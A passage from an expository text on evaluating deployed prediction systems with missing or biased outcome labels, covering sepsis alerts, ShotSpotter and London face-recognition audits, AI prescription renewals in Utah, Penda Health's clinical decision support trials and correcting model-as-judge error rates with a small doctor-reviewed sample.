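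The silent test ends when the alarm goes live, and it does not show whether doctors will respond usefully. Once staff rely on an alarm, it is difficult to silence it for another test. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so they ran only the old version silently while the new one sent alerts. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the new version could influence treatment and therefore the labels.

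### Withholding alerts at random

After launch, the hospital can keep a small part of the silent test going by withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients. Suppose staff receive no alert for 100 of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example. About 40 of them develop sepsis, for an estimated precision of 40%, with a Wilson interval of 31% to 50%. Among the other 900, about 180 develop sepsis, or 20%. The hospital learns from the same experiment that the model is still accurate and that the alerts prevent about half of the cases.

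The experiment also harms patients. With alerts, only about 20 of those 100 patients would have developed sepsis, so another 20 became ill because the hospital withheld the warning. In Wong and colleagues' study, about one in ten patients with sepsis died in hospital. At that rate, about two of those additional 20 would die.

Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians build an alarm into their work, it becomes part of the standard of care, and patients without it may be at risk or get less than their fair share of attention. The patients who bear this risk gain nothing from it, since the results help only later patients.

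The argument for withholding alerts is that hospitals know little about whether they help. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's alarm had improved patients' outcomes, and they consider that study open to serious bias. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary antibiotics or draw staff away from someone sicker. If hospitals never withhold alerts, a harmful alarm can also keep affecting every patient for years.

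Random withholding therefore seems easiest to defend when an alarm is new and unproven, especially if the hospital can't introduce it on every ward at once. It becomes very hard to defend for patients with high scores once a good trial has shown that the alerts save lives. A hospital might still withhold alerts for patients just above the threshold, whose benefit is least certain, but it would then learn little about how the model performs on the sickest.

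### Randomised or ordinary records?

In *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches by simulation. The team included FDA researchers, though the paper does not represent the agency's official views. They chose a condition less dangerous than sepsis, nausea and vomiting after surgery, partly because hospitals might be willing to randomise treatment for it. Their hypothetical model predicts each patient's risk with and without an anti-nausea drug.

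In the observational version, doctors choose the treatment and mostly follow the model, so simply comparing predictions with outcomes gives a biased result. If doctors leave out the drug mainly for patients at low risk, the model's predictions of "no nausea without the drug" will look more reliable than they would be for patients in general. The hospital can correct for this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their kind. If patients of a certain kind had a one-in-ten chance of going without the drug, each one who did counts ten times.

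This correction works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, which nobody can verify. It also fails if some kinds of patient always get the same treatment, which becomes more likely as the model becomes more accurate. In the randomised version, the hospital sets the probability of each treatment itself, so it knows the weights. Feng and colleagues let the hospital give a higher probability to the treatment that the model recommended, which makes the experiment less risky for patients.

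They then made the model inaccurate after the 500th patient by raising the true risk for 40% of the population, and measured how quickly each method raised an alarm. The uncorrected check did poorly. Using randomised data raised the alarm sooner when the change affected patients who took the drug, but later when it affected those who did not, because doctors left more patients without the drug than the randomised design did, which gave more data on them. The quickest methods looked for any group of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme, instead of tracking average accuracy.

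Feng and colleagues conclude that randomising better protects against the longest detection delays, while ordinary records are much more convenient and often nearly as good. Their simulation was small, and its monitoring methods started with information about which group of patients might be affected. It also included only one bias, though they list several others that a real hospital would face, such as doctors consulting the model only for difficult cases or being more likely to record nausea when the model had predicted it.

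### Adjusting for the treatment

Ansari and colleagues propose a way to recover the accuracy figures themselves:

true precision = measured precision − (change in the overall outcome rate caused by the model) / (share of patients flagged).

Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients were among 10,000 in the hospital. The alerts prevented 200 cases, so they lowered the overall rate by 2 percentage points. The corrected precision is 0.20 − (−0.02 / 0.10), or 40%, which is the true precision.

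The −2 points are hard to estimate. The hospital has to work out how many extra patients got treatment because of the alerts and how much the treatment lowered their risk. If it thought the treatment had prevented only 100 cases, the corrected precision would be 30%. The estimate of the treatment's effect again assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. Adding treatment to the model as another input can make matters worse, even though it looks simpler. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk.

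In simulations of a million patients, the corrected figures stayed close to the true values. But the method handles only one prediction per patient, while Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes. The share of unflagged patients who develop sepsis is a useful measure that needs no correction, as long as the model influences care only through its alerts. If that share rises, the hospital has a reason to investigate, although a sicker group of patients could also explain the rise.

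### Counting deaths instead of correct alerts

Since accuracy and benefit can move in opposite directions, van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to focus on patient outcomes. The simplest approach is to compare death rates before and after launch. In one such study of Epic's first model, Cull and colleagues (2023) found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began.

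Dutta and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record milder cases. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die, the death rate is 20%. If staff also record 50 patients with mild cases, and one of them dies, the rate falls to 14% even if the alarm saved nobody. Counting deaths among all admitted patients avoids this problem, but that rate could still change with the season or with other improvements in care. If deaths don't fall, the model may still be accurate, but staff may be ignoring it.

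Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test. The hospital randomly chooses which clinicians receive the alerts, then compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. Randomising clinicians instead of patients also means that no clinician has to work with an alarm that is switched off for some patients.

Such a trial has to be very large. About 0.7% of the patients in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital. Even if an alarm prevented a tenth of those deaths, a trial with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect would need about 206,000 patients in each group. The two groups together would have nearly twice as many patients as the four health systems supplied. This calculation is for patients whose outcomes are independent. Randomising by clinician would raise the number needed, because patients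 of the same doctor tend to receive similar care.

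## Gunshot sensors and police face recognition: only alerts are checked

A hospital can find out which patients developed sepsis without an alarm, because it keeps records on everyone it treats. Police who use gunshot sensors or face recognition mostly check only the alerts. Officers go to the place where the system reported a shot, or stop the person it identified. This produces selective labels, like those in a bank's loan records. At best, the checks can show the system's precision, but not how many shots or wanted people it missed.

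### From a loud noise to a police report

The best-known gunshot detector is ShotSpotter, made by the American company SoundThinking. Microphones around a neighbourhood pick up loud, sudden noises. Software assesses whether each might be gunfire and locates its source from the times and angles at which the sound reached several sensors. An employee then listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave, and either alerts the police or dismisses the noise. This is meant to take less than a minute, and in New York it took 43 seconds on average in June 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024. Most noises never become alerts, so police have no reason to investigate them.

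After an alert, officers search for victims, witnesses and shell casings. In Chicago, they then report an outcome code to the city's dispatch centre. The label therefore arrives quickly, often in under an hour, but it records only what officers found on that visit.

### What auditors found in Chicago and New York

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined all 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. In 4,556 cases, or 9.1%, the outcome code indicated a crime that probably involved a gun. But 8,346 alerts had no outcome code. Excluding them raises the share to 10.9%. If police had found evidence after all of them, the share would be 26%. The count also includes alerts that dispatchers marked as duplicates, so one shooting may appear more than once.

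The codes were not designed for this purpose. About 70% of the recorded outcomes were "other police service", which doesn't show whether officers thought there had been a shot. The auditors also tried to match alerts to reports of police stops. Both records should have carried the same ten-digit event number. In about 80% of the matched cases, however, officers had written only the last five digits, and the auditors had to reconstruct the rest. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* reports the office's complaint that police record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis" of the technology.

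In New York, auditors compared alerts with the police department's own tracking records for eight months in 2022 and 2023. Police counted a shooting as confirmed if they found physical evidence, video, a witness or a victim, made an arrest on the spot, or received a 911 call reporting it. The confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20% a month. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts:

| Result of the first investigation | Alerts | Share |
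|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed, for lack of evidence | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

The auditors estimated that the unconfirmed and unfounded alerts took up 427 hours that month, or twice that if two officers went each time. The department did not track this time, so the auditors had to combine two databases by hand to calculate it.

### "No evidence found" and "no shot fired"

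A shot can easily leave nothing for police to find. The gunman may pick up the casings or fire a revolver, which doesn't eject them, and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* makes this argument and adds that the Chicago data come from a time of pandemic and unrest. New York's police also pointed out that detectives may confirm a shooting later. The department did not record such changes, so the auditors could not measure their effect.

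The confirmed share depends on two quantities:

confirmed share = precision × share of real shots for which police find evidence.

If police confirm 13% of alerts and find evidence of half of all real shots, 26% of alerts are right. If they find evidence of only one real shot in seven, about 91% are right. The June 2023 records are consistent with either case. If officers were right about the 122 confirmed shootings and the 47 unfounded alerts, between 13% and 95% of that month's alerts were right.

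To narrow this range, a city could measure how often officers find casings or witnesses when they already know someone fired a gun, for example from a camera recording. Those shootings may leave more evidence than others, but even a rough figure would be useful.

SoundThinking argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, since it includes a recording, a time and a place. But the software and the reviewer have already used that recording to decide that the noise was a shot, so it can't confirm their decision independently. A fairer test would give outside experts a random sample of recordings from alerts, mixed with recordings of known gunshots and fireworks, without telling them which was which.

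A similar problem affects the claim that most gunfire goes unreported. Both the Chicago report and SoundThinking's auditors cite research published by the Brookings Institution, which found that only about 12% of gunfire incidents in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call. That research used ShotSpotter data, so if some alerts were really fireworks, they would have counted as unreported shootings.

### An error rate based on complaints

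SoundThinking says that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate and that 0.5% of its alerts are false. The company hired Edgeworth Economics, a consulting firm, to check these figures. The firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) put accuracy in 2022 at 97.63%, counting false alerts, missed shots and wrong locations as errors. False alerts made up 0.36% of the 270,367 alerts that year.

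An error enters this calculation only if a customer reports it and SoundThinking agrees. Edgeworth Economics recalculated the rates from the company's records, but did not investigate a sample of alerts. In effect,

reported false-alert rate = true false-alert rate × share of false alerts that customers report and the company accepts.

If customers successfully report one false alert in ten, a reported rate of 0.36% means a true rate of 3.6%, and if they report one in a hundred, the true rate is 36%. Police have little reason to complain when they find nothing, because they usually can't tell whether the alert was false.

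Edgeworth Economics tested whether customers who rarely report errors were distorting the result. When it removed them, or assumed they reported errors as often as slightly more active customers, accuracy fell by less than 1%. This is a sensible check for the effect of a few customers who report unusually few errors, but it can't detect under-reporting by nearly all customers.

New York's records suggest that such under-reporting is large. Police there judged 47 alerts, or 5%, unfounded in June 2023, about 14 times the 0.36% false-alert rate in the company's audit. At that pace, New York alone would have about 560 unfounded alerts a year, while the audit counted roughly 970 for all customers in 2022. One month in one city is a small sample, and officers may sometimes mistake a real shot for firecrackers. But the audit's rate is unlikely to be close to the true one unless New York was very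 unusual.

### A target that more false alerts would help to meet

SoundThinking also points out that its contracts guarantee 90% accuracy. In New York, the contract measured this as

alerts / (alerts + shots the sensors missed + shots the software or reviewers dismissed).

This score counts every alert as a success, whether or not there was a shot, so it only resembles sensitivity. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and five dismissed ones, for a score of 78%. Another 165 false alerts, from slammed doors for example, would have raised the score to 90%, enough to meet the target.

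The formula also counts a missed shooting only if police learned about it some other way and confirmed it, while an alert counts without confirmation. If police had confirmed a fifth of Manhattan's 105 alerts, the highest monthly confirmation rate the auditors found in the city, the system would have caught 21 confirmed shootings and missed 30, for a sensitivity of 41%. Even that figure leaves out shots that neither the sensors nor any caller reported.

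The contract's score can also be low when the share of confirmed alerts is high. The auditors chose July 2022 because it had the lowest contract score of the financial year, but it had the highest share of confirmed alerts of the eight months they examined.

### SoundThinking's reply and the contract dispute

SoundThinking told Smart Cities Dive that the New York audit focused on the wrong metrics. The company emphasises the victims police find because of an alert, and says ShotSpotter led Chicago police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911. If that count is right, it is a strong argument for the system even if most alerts are false, since a city may reasonably accept many wasted trips to save one life. But the city still needs the false-alert rate to weigh that benefit against the wasted trips.

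The company also argues that police would stop trusting ShotSpotter if it kept sending them on pointless trips. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because Chicago's rules require an immediate response to every alert, whether or not officers trust the system.

The audit advised New York's police not to renew the contract without a fuller evaluation, but they disagreed and signed an extension. New York City Comptroller Brad Lander declined to register it, according to his office's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*. The main objections were legal, including that the extension went beyond the renewal the original contract allowed. Lander's office also repeated that the contract rewards over-reporting and has no penalty for false alerts.

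### How London's police log face recognition

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) can check an alert much more easily, because officers can ask the person for identification. In live face recognition, cameras film people in a public place while software compares each face with a watchlist of photographs. If the similarity score reaches a set threshold, the software alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

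The Met publishes figures for every deployment. For example, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (Metropolitan Police, 2026) reports that on 18 March 2026 cameras ran for five and a quarter hours on the High Road in Wood Green, with 17,338 people on the watchlist. They scanned about 31,360 faces and produced 22 alerts, of which 19 were confirmed as correct, one was listed as correct but unconfirmed, and two were false. Police arrested ten people, dealt with one in another way and took no action on 11.

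The rows for January to August 2026 add up to about 240 deployments, 4 million faces, 2,370 alerts and 1,230 arrests. Thirteen alerts were confirmed as false, and about 40 were listed as true but unconfirmed. The share of false alerts was therefore between about 0.5%, if every unconfirmed alert was correct, and about 2%, if every one was wrong. This is far narrower than the range from New York's records for ShotSpotter.

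The log has some mistakes. The entry for King's Cross on 16 May lists three alerts and three arrests but no true or false alerts, and a few other rows don't add up. These errors are too small to change the overall results, and outsiders can find them only because the Met publishes figures for each deployment separately.

### Which denominator?

| Measure, January to August 2026 | Result | What it describes |
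|---|---|---|
| False alerts ÷ faces seen | 0.0003% | The risk to someone walking past |
| False alerts ÷ all alerts | 0.5% | The chance that an alert picks out the wrong person |
| Arrests ÷ faces seen | 0.03% | How many people police scan to make one arrest |
| Arrests ÷ all alerts | 52% | How often an alert is followed by an arrest |

The Metropolitan Police calculates its false alert rate per face. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%, and 962 arrests for the year to September 2025. The force's own *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces "last year".

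Dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned makes almost any system look good, because nearly everyone who walks past is unlike anyone on the watchlist. In Wood Green, the published false alert rate was 0.006%, but two of the 22 alerts, or 9%, were wrong. The second figure is more useful to an officer deciding how firmly to treat the person in front of them. South East Londoner reports that the share of the Met's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

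Critics often divide the number of arrests by the number of faces scanned. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, pointed out that the Met scanned nearly two million people in 2024 and made 804 arrests, a rate of 0.04%, according to Computer Weekly. This rate doesn't measure the software's accuracy, because even a perfect system would lead to few arrests if few wanted people walked past. But it is relevant to whether the arrests justify scanning so many people.

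Also, a correct alert means only that the person was on the watchlist, not that police had grounds for an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a privacy campaign group, objected that most of the people flagged in the Met's 2025 annual report were not wanted for arrest.

A trial by London's rail police shows how little the false alert rate per face can reveal. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. The false alert rate was therefore at most 0.0002%, slightly lower than the Met's.

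### Who gets the false alerts

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference precisely (the Wilson interval for the Black share runs from 49% to 94%), but they are enough to justify an investigation. If a third of the people walking past had been Black and everyone had faced the same risk of a false alert, the chance of eight or more of the ten alerts concerning Black people would have been about 0.3%.

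The public log doesn't record the ethnicity of the people the cameras saw, so nobody can use it to calculate the risk for each group. The risk also depends on the watchlist. If it contains many photographs of young Black men, an innocent young Black man has more people to be mistaken for, even if the software compares all faces equally well.

Nobody was arrested because of a false alert that year, but a false alert can do harm without an arrest. A man named Thompson, who brought a legal challenge, said officers held him for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents. The Met has since won a judicial review of its use of the technology.

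### Wanted people whom the cameras miss

The Met's log has no column for misses. If someone on the watchlist walks past and the software doesn't recognise them, the log counts them only as another face scanned. On 21 August 2026, cameras in Shoreditch scanned 2,953 faces and produced no alerts. That could mean nobody on the watchlist walked past, or that the software missed everyone who did. The lack of arrests in the rail trial is equally hard to interpret.

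The published log would be the same whether the software missed a few hundred people on the watchlist or more than a thousand. The Met had about 2,360 alerts from January to August 2026 that were not confirmed as false. If the software recognises 90% of the people on the watchlist who pass the cameras, it missed about 260, but if it recognises 60%, it missed about 1,570.

Police could reduce false alerts further by raising the threshold, which the Met set at 0.64 for all these deployments, but the software would then miss more wanted people. The Met publishes false alerts but not misses, so a change that made the system less useful could look like an improvement.

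### Sending known faces past the cameras

Testers can measure missed matches by putting volunteers on the watchlist and asking them to walk past the cameras. They know which volunteers should have triggered an alert, so they can count the ones the system missed. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, has used this method to test live face recognition.

Suppose 200 volunteers walk past and the software recognises 180. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a Wilson interval of 85% to 93%. If only 20 of the volunteers belong to a particular ethnic group and the software recognises 18 of them, the interval for that group is 70% to 97%. A test large enough to measure overall sensitivity can therefore be too small to show whether the software works equally well for everyone.

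Results from volunteers will probably be too favourable. Volunteers can supply a recent, clear photograph, while the police may have only an old or blurred one. Volunteers also have no reason to hide, but a wanted person who notices the police van may look down, put up a hood or take another street. Results from a quiet pavement may not apply to Oxford Circus, where people in the crowd could easily block each other from view. The Met's cameras scanned about 50,000 faces there in six hours one day in July 2026. The results also apply only to the threshold, software and camera positions tested.

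The Met could deal with some of these problems by seeding every deployment with volunteers. Five different volunteers at each of 240 deployments would provide 1,200 test cases in eight months, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about two percentage points. Some volunteers could supply ten-year-old photographs, and others could look at their phones as they walk. This would take a few hours of people's time per deployment, and a sudden drop in recognition would show up within weeks.

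Cities could test gunshot sensors in the same way. Police could safely fire guns at known times and places, and set off fireworks at others, without telling the company's reviewers. The city could then count how many gunshots the system missed and how many fireworks it reported as gunfire. Location would matter, because ShotSpotter blamed some of its misses in Manhattan on noise and dense buildings in Harlem, and a test in an open park would not reveal that weakness.

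## Medical chatbots and AI prescribing: outcomes that are rarely learned

Usually nobody checks what happens after a medical chatbot answers a question, whereas officers at least search the scene after a gunshot alert. The chatbot's developer can store the whole conversation but has no link to what the patient did next or whether it helped.

### Why a conversation is hard to score

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache for three days. The chatbot could reasonably ask whether the pain came on suddenly, suggest a painkiller, or advise her to see a doctor if it lasts until the weekend. Because several answers would be acceptable, the log can't be checked against a single right one. She closes the chat before the outcome is known. If the headache was harmless, she will recover whatever the chatbot wrote. If it was a sign of bleeding in the brain, she may end up in a hospital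 where the staff don't know about the conversation.

Code from the same model is much easier to check. A programmer can write tests in advance, such as one that checks whether an invoice adds up to the right total, and run them on every new version within seconds. Tests can miss faults, but the programmer doesn't have to wait to see what a customer does.

*More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of how patients use language models over time, describes a woman who asked two models about her symptoms. Both recommended an immediate ear examination, and she went to get one. The researchers know she went because she took part in their study, while the models' developers would have seen only her questions.

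Developers study conversations in bulk. Anthropic's Clio, for example, uses a language model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that analysts can see what people use its chatbot for without reading individual chats. Analysts could learn from such a tool that questions about blood pressure drugs had doubled, or that many users seemed confused by the answers, but not whether anyone took the wrong dose, because that happens after the conversation.

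When outcomes are unknown, evaluators usually grade the answer itself. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes how evaluators write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and have doctors or another model apply it. For the headache, the rubric might require a question about sudden onset and a warning about when to go to hospital. Evaluators can also split an answer into statements and check each against a reference text. Both methods measure only the quality of the advice, which a patient can ignore or misunderstand.

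Researchers can test whether AI helps patients by using invented illnesses. Doctors and a team led by the University of Oxford wrote ten medical scenarios for a randomised trial of whether AI helped people decide what to do. It helped no more than other methods, such as an ordinary internet search, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). Newer models might do better. The trial could score every decision only because the researchers already knew what was wrong with the "patient", which a developer almost never knows about a real user.

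### Utah's three phases

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic handles prescription renewals. State and federal law do not normally allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A renewal should be easier to check than a general conversation, because the system either approves it or passes the case to a doctor, and Doctronic knows who the patient is.

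The patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription label or pill bottle. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change the treatment or renew controlled substances.

The pilot relaxes doctors' review in stages, set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed:

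| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some published accounts differ from the agreement, which counts patients and sets no quota for any drug class. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample.

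That difference is important for safety. The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, so 250 renewals in each class would mean 2,250 reviews before the first relaxation. Only five of the 192 drugs, such as apixaban, prevent blood clots, and a mistake with these can cause serious bleeding or a stroke. If the first 250 patients' requests were spread evenly over the list, doctors would see only six or seven requests for these five drugs.

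The agreement also names the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves to the next phase, which leaves the state to decide afterwards what is good enough.

In phase one, a doctor can stop an unsafe renewal, but in phase two the patient may already have collected the pills by the time a doctor reviews it. By phase three, most unsafe renewals will never reach a reviewer. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month and ten are unsafe. If doctors review a random 5% of renewals, they will see none of the ten in about 60% of months. If they review 10%, they will still see none in about 35% of months.

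### What the first results measure

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

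A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This second review could only raise the figure, because it left out the recommendations the first doctor had approved. If second doctors had reviewed those, they would probably have objected to a few. The 91% is the fairer figure for agreement with one doctor. A second review of randomly chosen approvals would show how many mistakes the first doctors had missed.

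The sample was also small. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, so the results probably cover fewer than 250 patients. Even 250 patients with one request each would have produced only about 180 recommendations, giving a Wilson interval of 86% to 94% for the 91% agreement rate. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review.

These figures measure whether doctors agreed with the AI, not what happened to the patients. The doctors worked from information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention one, they could easily approve the AI's resulting mistake.

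The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". It also provides for an annual review of clinical outcomes in phase three, but none of its listed benchmarks measures a patient's health. A patient who faints from low blood pressure may call an ambulance or their usual doctor, and neither has any particular reason to tell Doctronic.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Even if someone would have noticed every case of serious harm, finding none among 1,250 patients would, by the 3/n rule, be compatible with a rate of up to 24 in 10,000.

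### The doctors' objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after the agreement was made. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That is a good reason during phase one, but the board was worried about what would happen when those reviews ended.

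The American College of Physicians also objects to renewals without a doctor's review at the time, arguing that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Doctronic replies that many requests are routine and that delays cause harm too, since patients may run out of medicine and stop taking it. Both could be right, but doctors' agreement with the AI can't show which effect is larger. To find out, the state would have to compare the health of patients who used the system with that of similar patients who did not.

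Access to medical records could supply some of the missing outcomes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the record held by a patient's regular provider. The aim is to improve renewal decisions, but the same record could later show a hospital visit or an abnormal blood test.

### Penda: grading a sample of visits

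Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult reads their notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal means a possible safety problem. The clinician must acknowledge it but can reject the advice.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 for whom it ran without showing its output. Penda had assigned its staff to the two groups at random within each clinic. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, but the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579.

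The researchers had 108 doctors grade a random sample of 5,666 visits. The doctors did not know which clinicians had used AI. They scored the patient's history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main study period, clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

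The tool made little difference until people used it properly. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then made the software more reliable, coached its staff and showed each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%.

The graders saw only the written record. Clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may have been better note-keeping. This matters less for a wrong prescription, which appears in the record either way. OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

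Safety findings can depend heavily on who does the grading. Penda's own team had reviewed 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no unsafe answers. A panel of doctors later reviewed 1,469 records from the same version and found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 random cases is about 0.03%. Penda's team may have counted only major concerns, which the panel found in 2.5% of records. The chance of finding none in 100 cases would then be about 8%.

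### What happened to Penda's patients

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit and asks how they feel. In the 2025 study, about 39% answered. Of these, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because about 61% of patients didn't answer, even a clear difference would have been hard to trust.

Patients' behaviour was also a misleading guide to quality. Of the patients given inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicines they felt they needed. A company that used return visits or satisfaction as its outcome label could reward unnecessary antibiotics.

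A later trial put far more effort into finding out what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and kept calling those who did not answer. They lost contact with 90, or about 1%. Six Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which clinicians had AI, then decided which patients had experienced treatment failure. Treatment failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

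Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment may have reversed the direction of the difference because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other.

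Doctors who reassessed 2,000 of the trial's visits found better diagnoses and treatment plans with AI. This doesn't contradict the outcomes, because many of the patients had infections or fevers, and most such patients recover within two weeks even after a mediocre consultation. The trial was also designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest change in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

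The trial shows that follow-up calls can reach nearly everyone, but knowing the outcomes may not be enough to measure a small benefit. Doctors' grades are sensitive to much smaller changes, so evaluators have good reason to use both grades and outcomes, as long as no one reports a drop in the errors doctors find as an improvement in patients' health.

### One model grading another

Doctors' time limits how many visits they can grade, so Korom and colleagues also gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same instructions. The models could grade every visit. The table shows how much each set of grades suggested that AI Consult had reduced errors:

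| Type of error | Doctors | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

The models agreed with doctors slightly more than doctors agreed with each other. Two doctors scoring the same patient history were within one point of each other 78% of the time, while GPT-4.1 was within one point of a doctor 87% of the time. A grader can do well on this measure by sticking to middle scores, since one that always gave a 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4.

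A stricter measure is kappa, which runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. On whether the history contained an error, kappa was 0.26 between two doctors, 0.28 between GPT-4.1 and a doctor, and 0.31 between o3 and a doctor. The models agreed with a doctor as well as another doctor did, but agreement was low in all three cases.

GPT-4.1's grades agreed well with the doctors' on single visits, but the overall results differed. The 95% range for the fall in treatment errors was 19% to 24% for GPT-4.1 and 7% to 18% for the doctors, with no overlap. AI Consult is itself a language model that comments on clinicians' notes, and Korom and colleagues suggest the results may differ because its users learned to write notes that such models rate highly. Grading more visits would narrow the model's range but not remove this bias.

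Doctronic's agreement with Utah also provides for a model to review every patient interaction. That could find obvious faults quickly and cheaply. But the model's assessment is a surrogate label, like one taken from a radiologist's report, and someone has to measure how often it is wrong.

### Correcting the judge with a small sample

Suppose a company has 10,000 chatbot answers, and a model acting as judge marks 4% of them as errors. Doctors review 500 answers chosen at random. They find errors in 6%, while the judge marks about 4.5% of the same 500. The judge's rate in the sample is 1.5 percentage points too low, so the company adds that difference to the overall rate:

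4% + (6% − 4.5%) = 5.5%.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Its formula for an average is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ)).

The first sum covers all N answers and the second covers the n that doctors reviewed. For each answer X, f(X) is 1 if the judge marks an error and 0 if not, and Y is the doctor's verdict in the same form.

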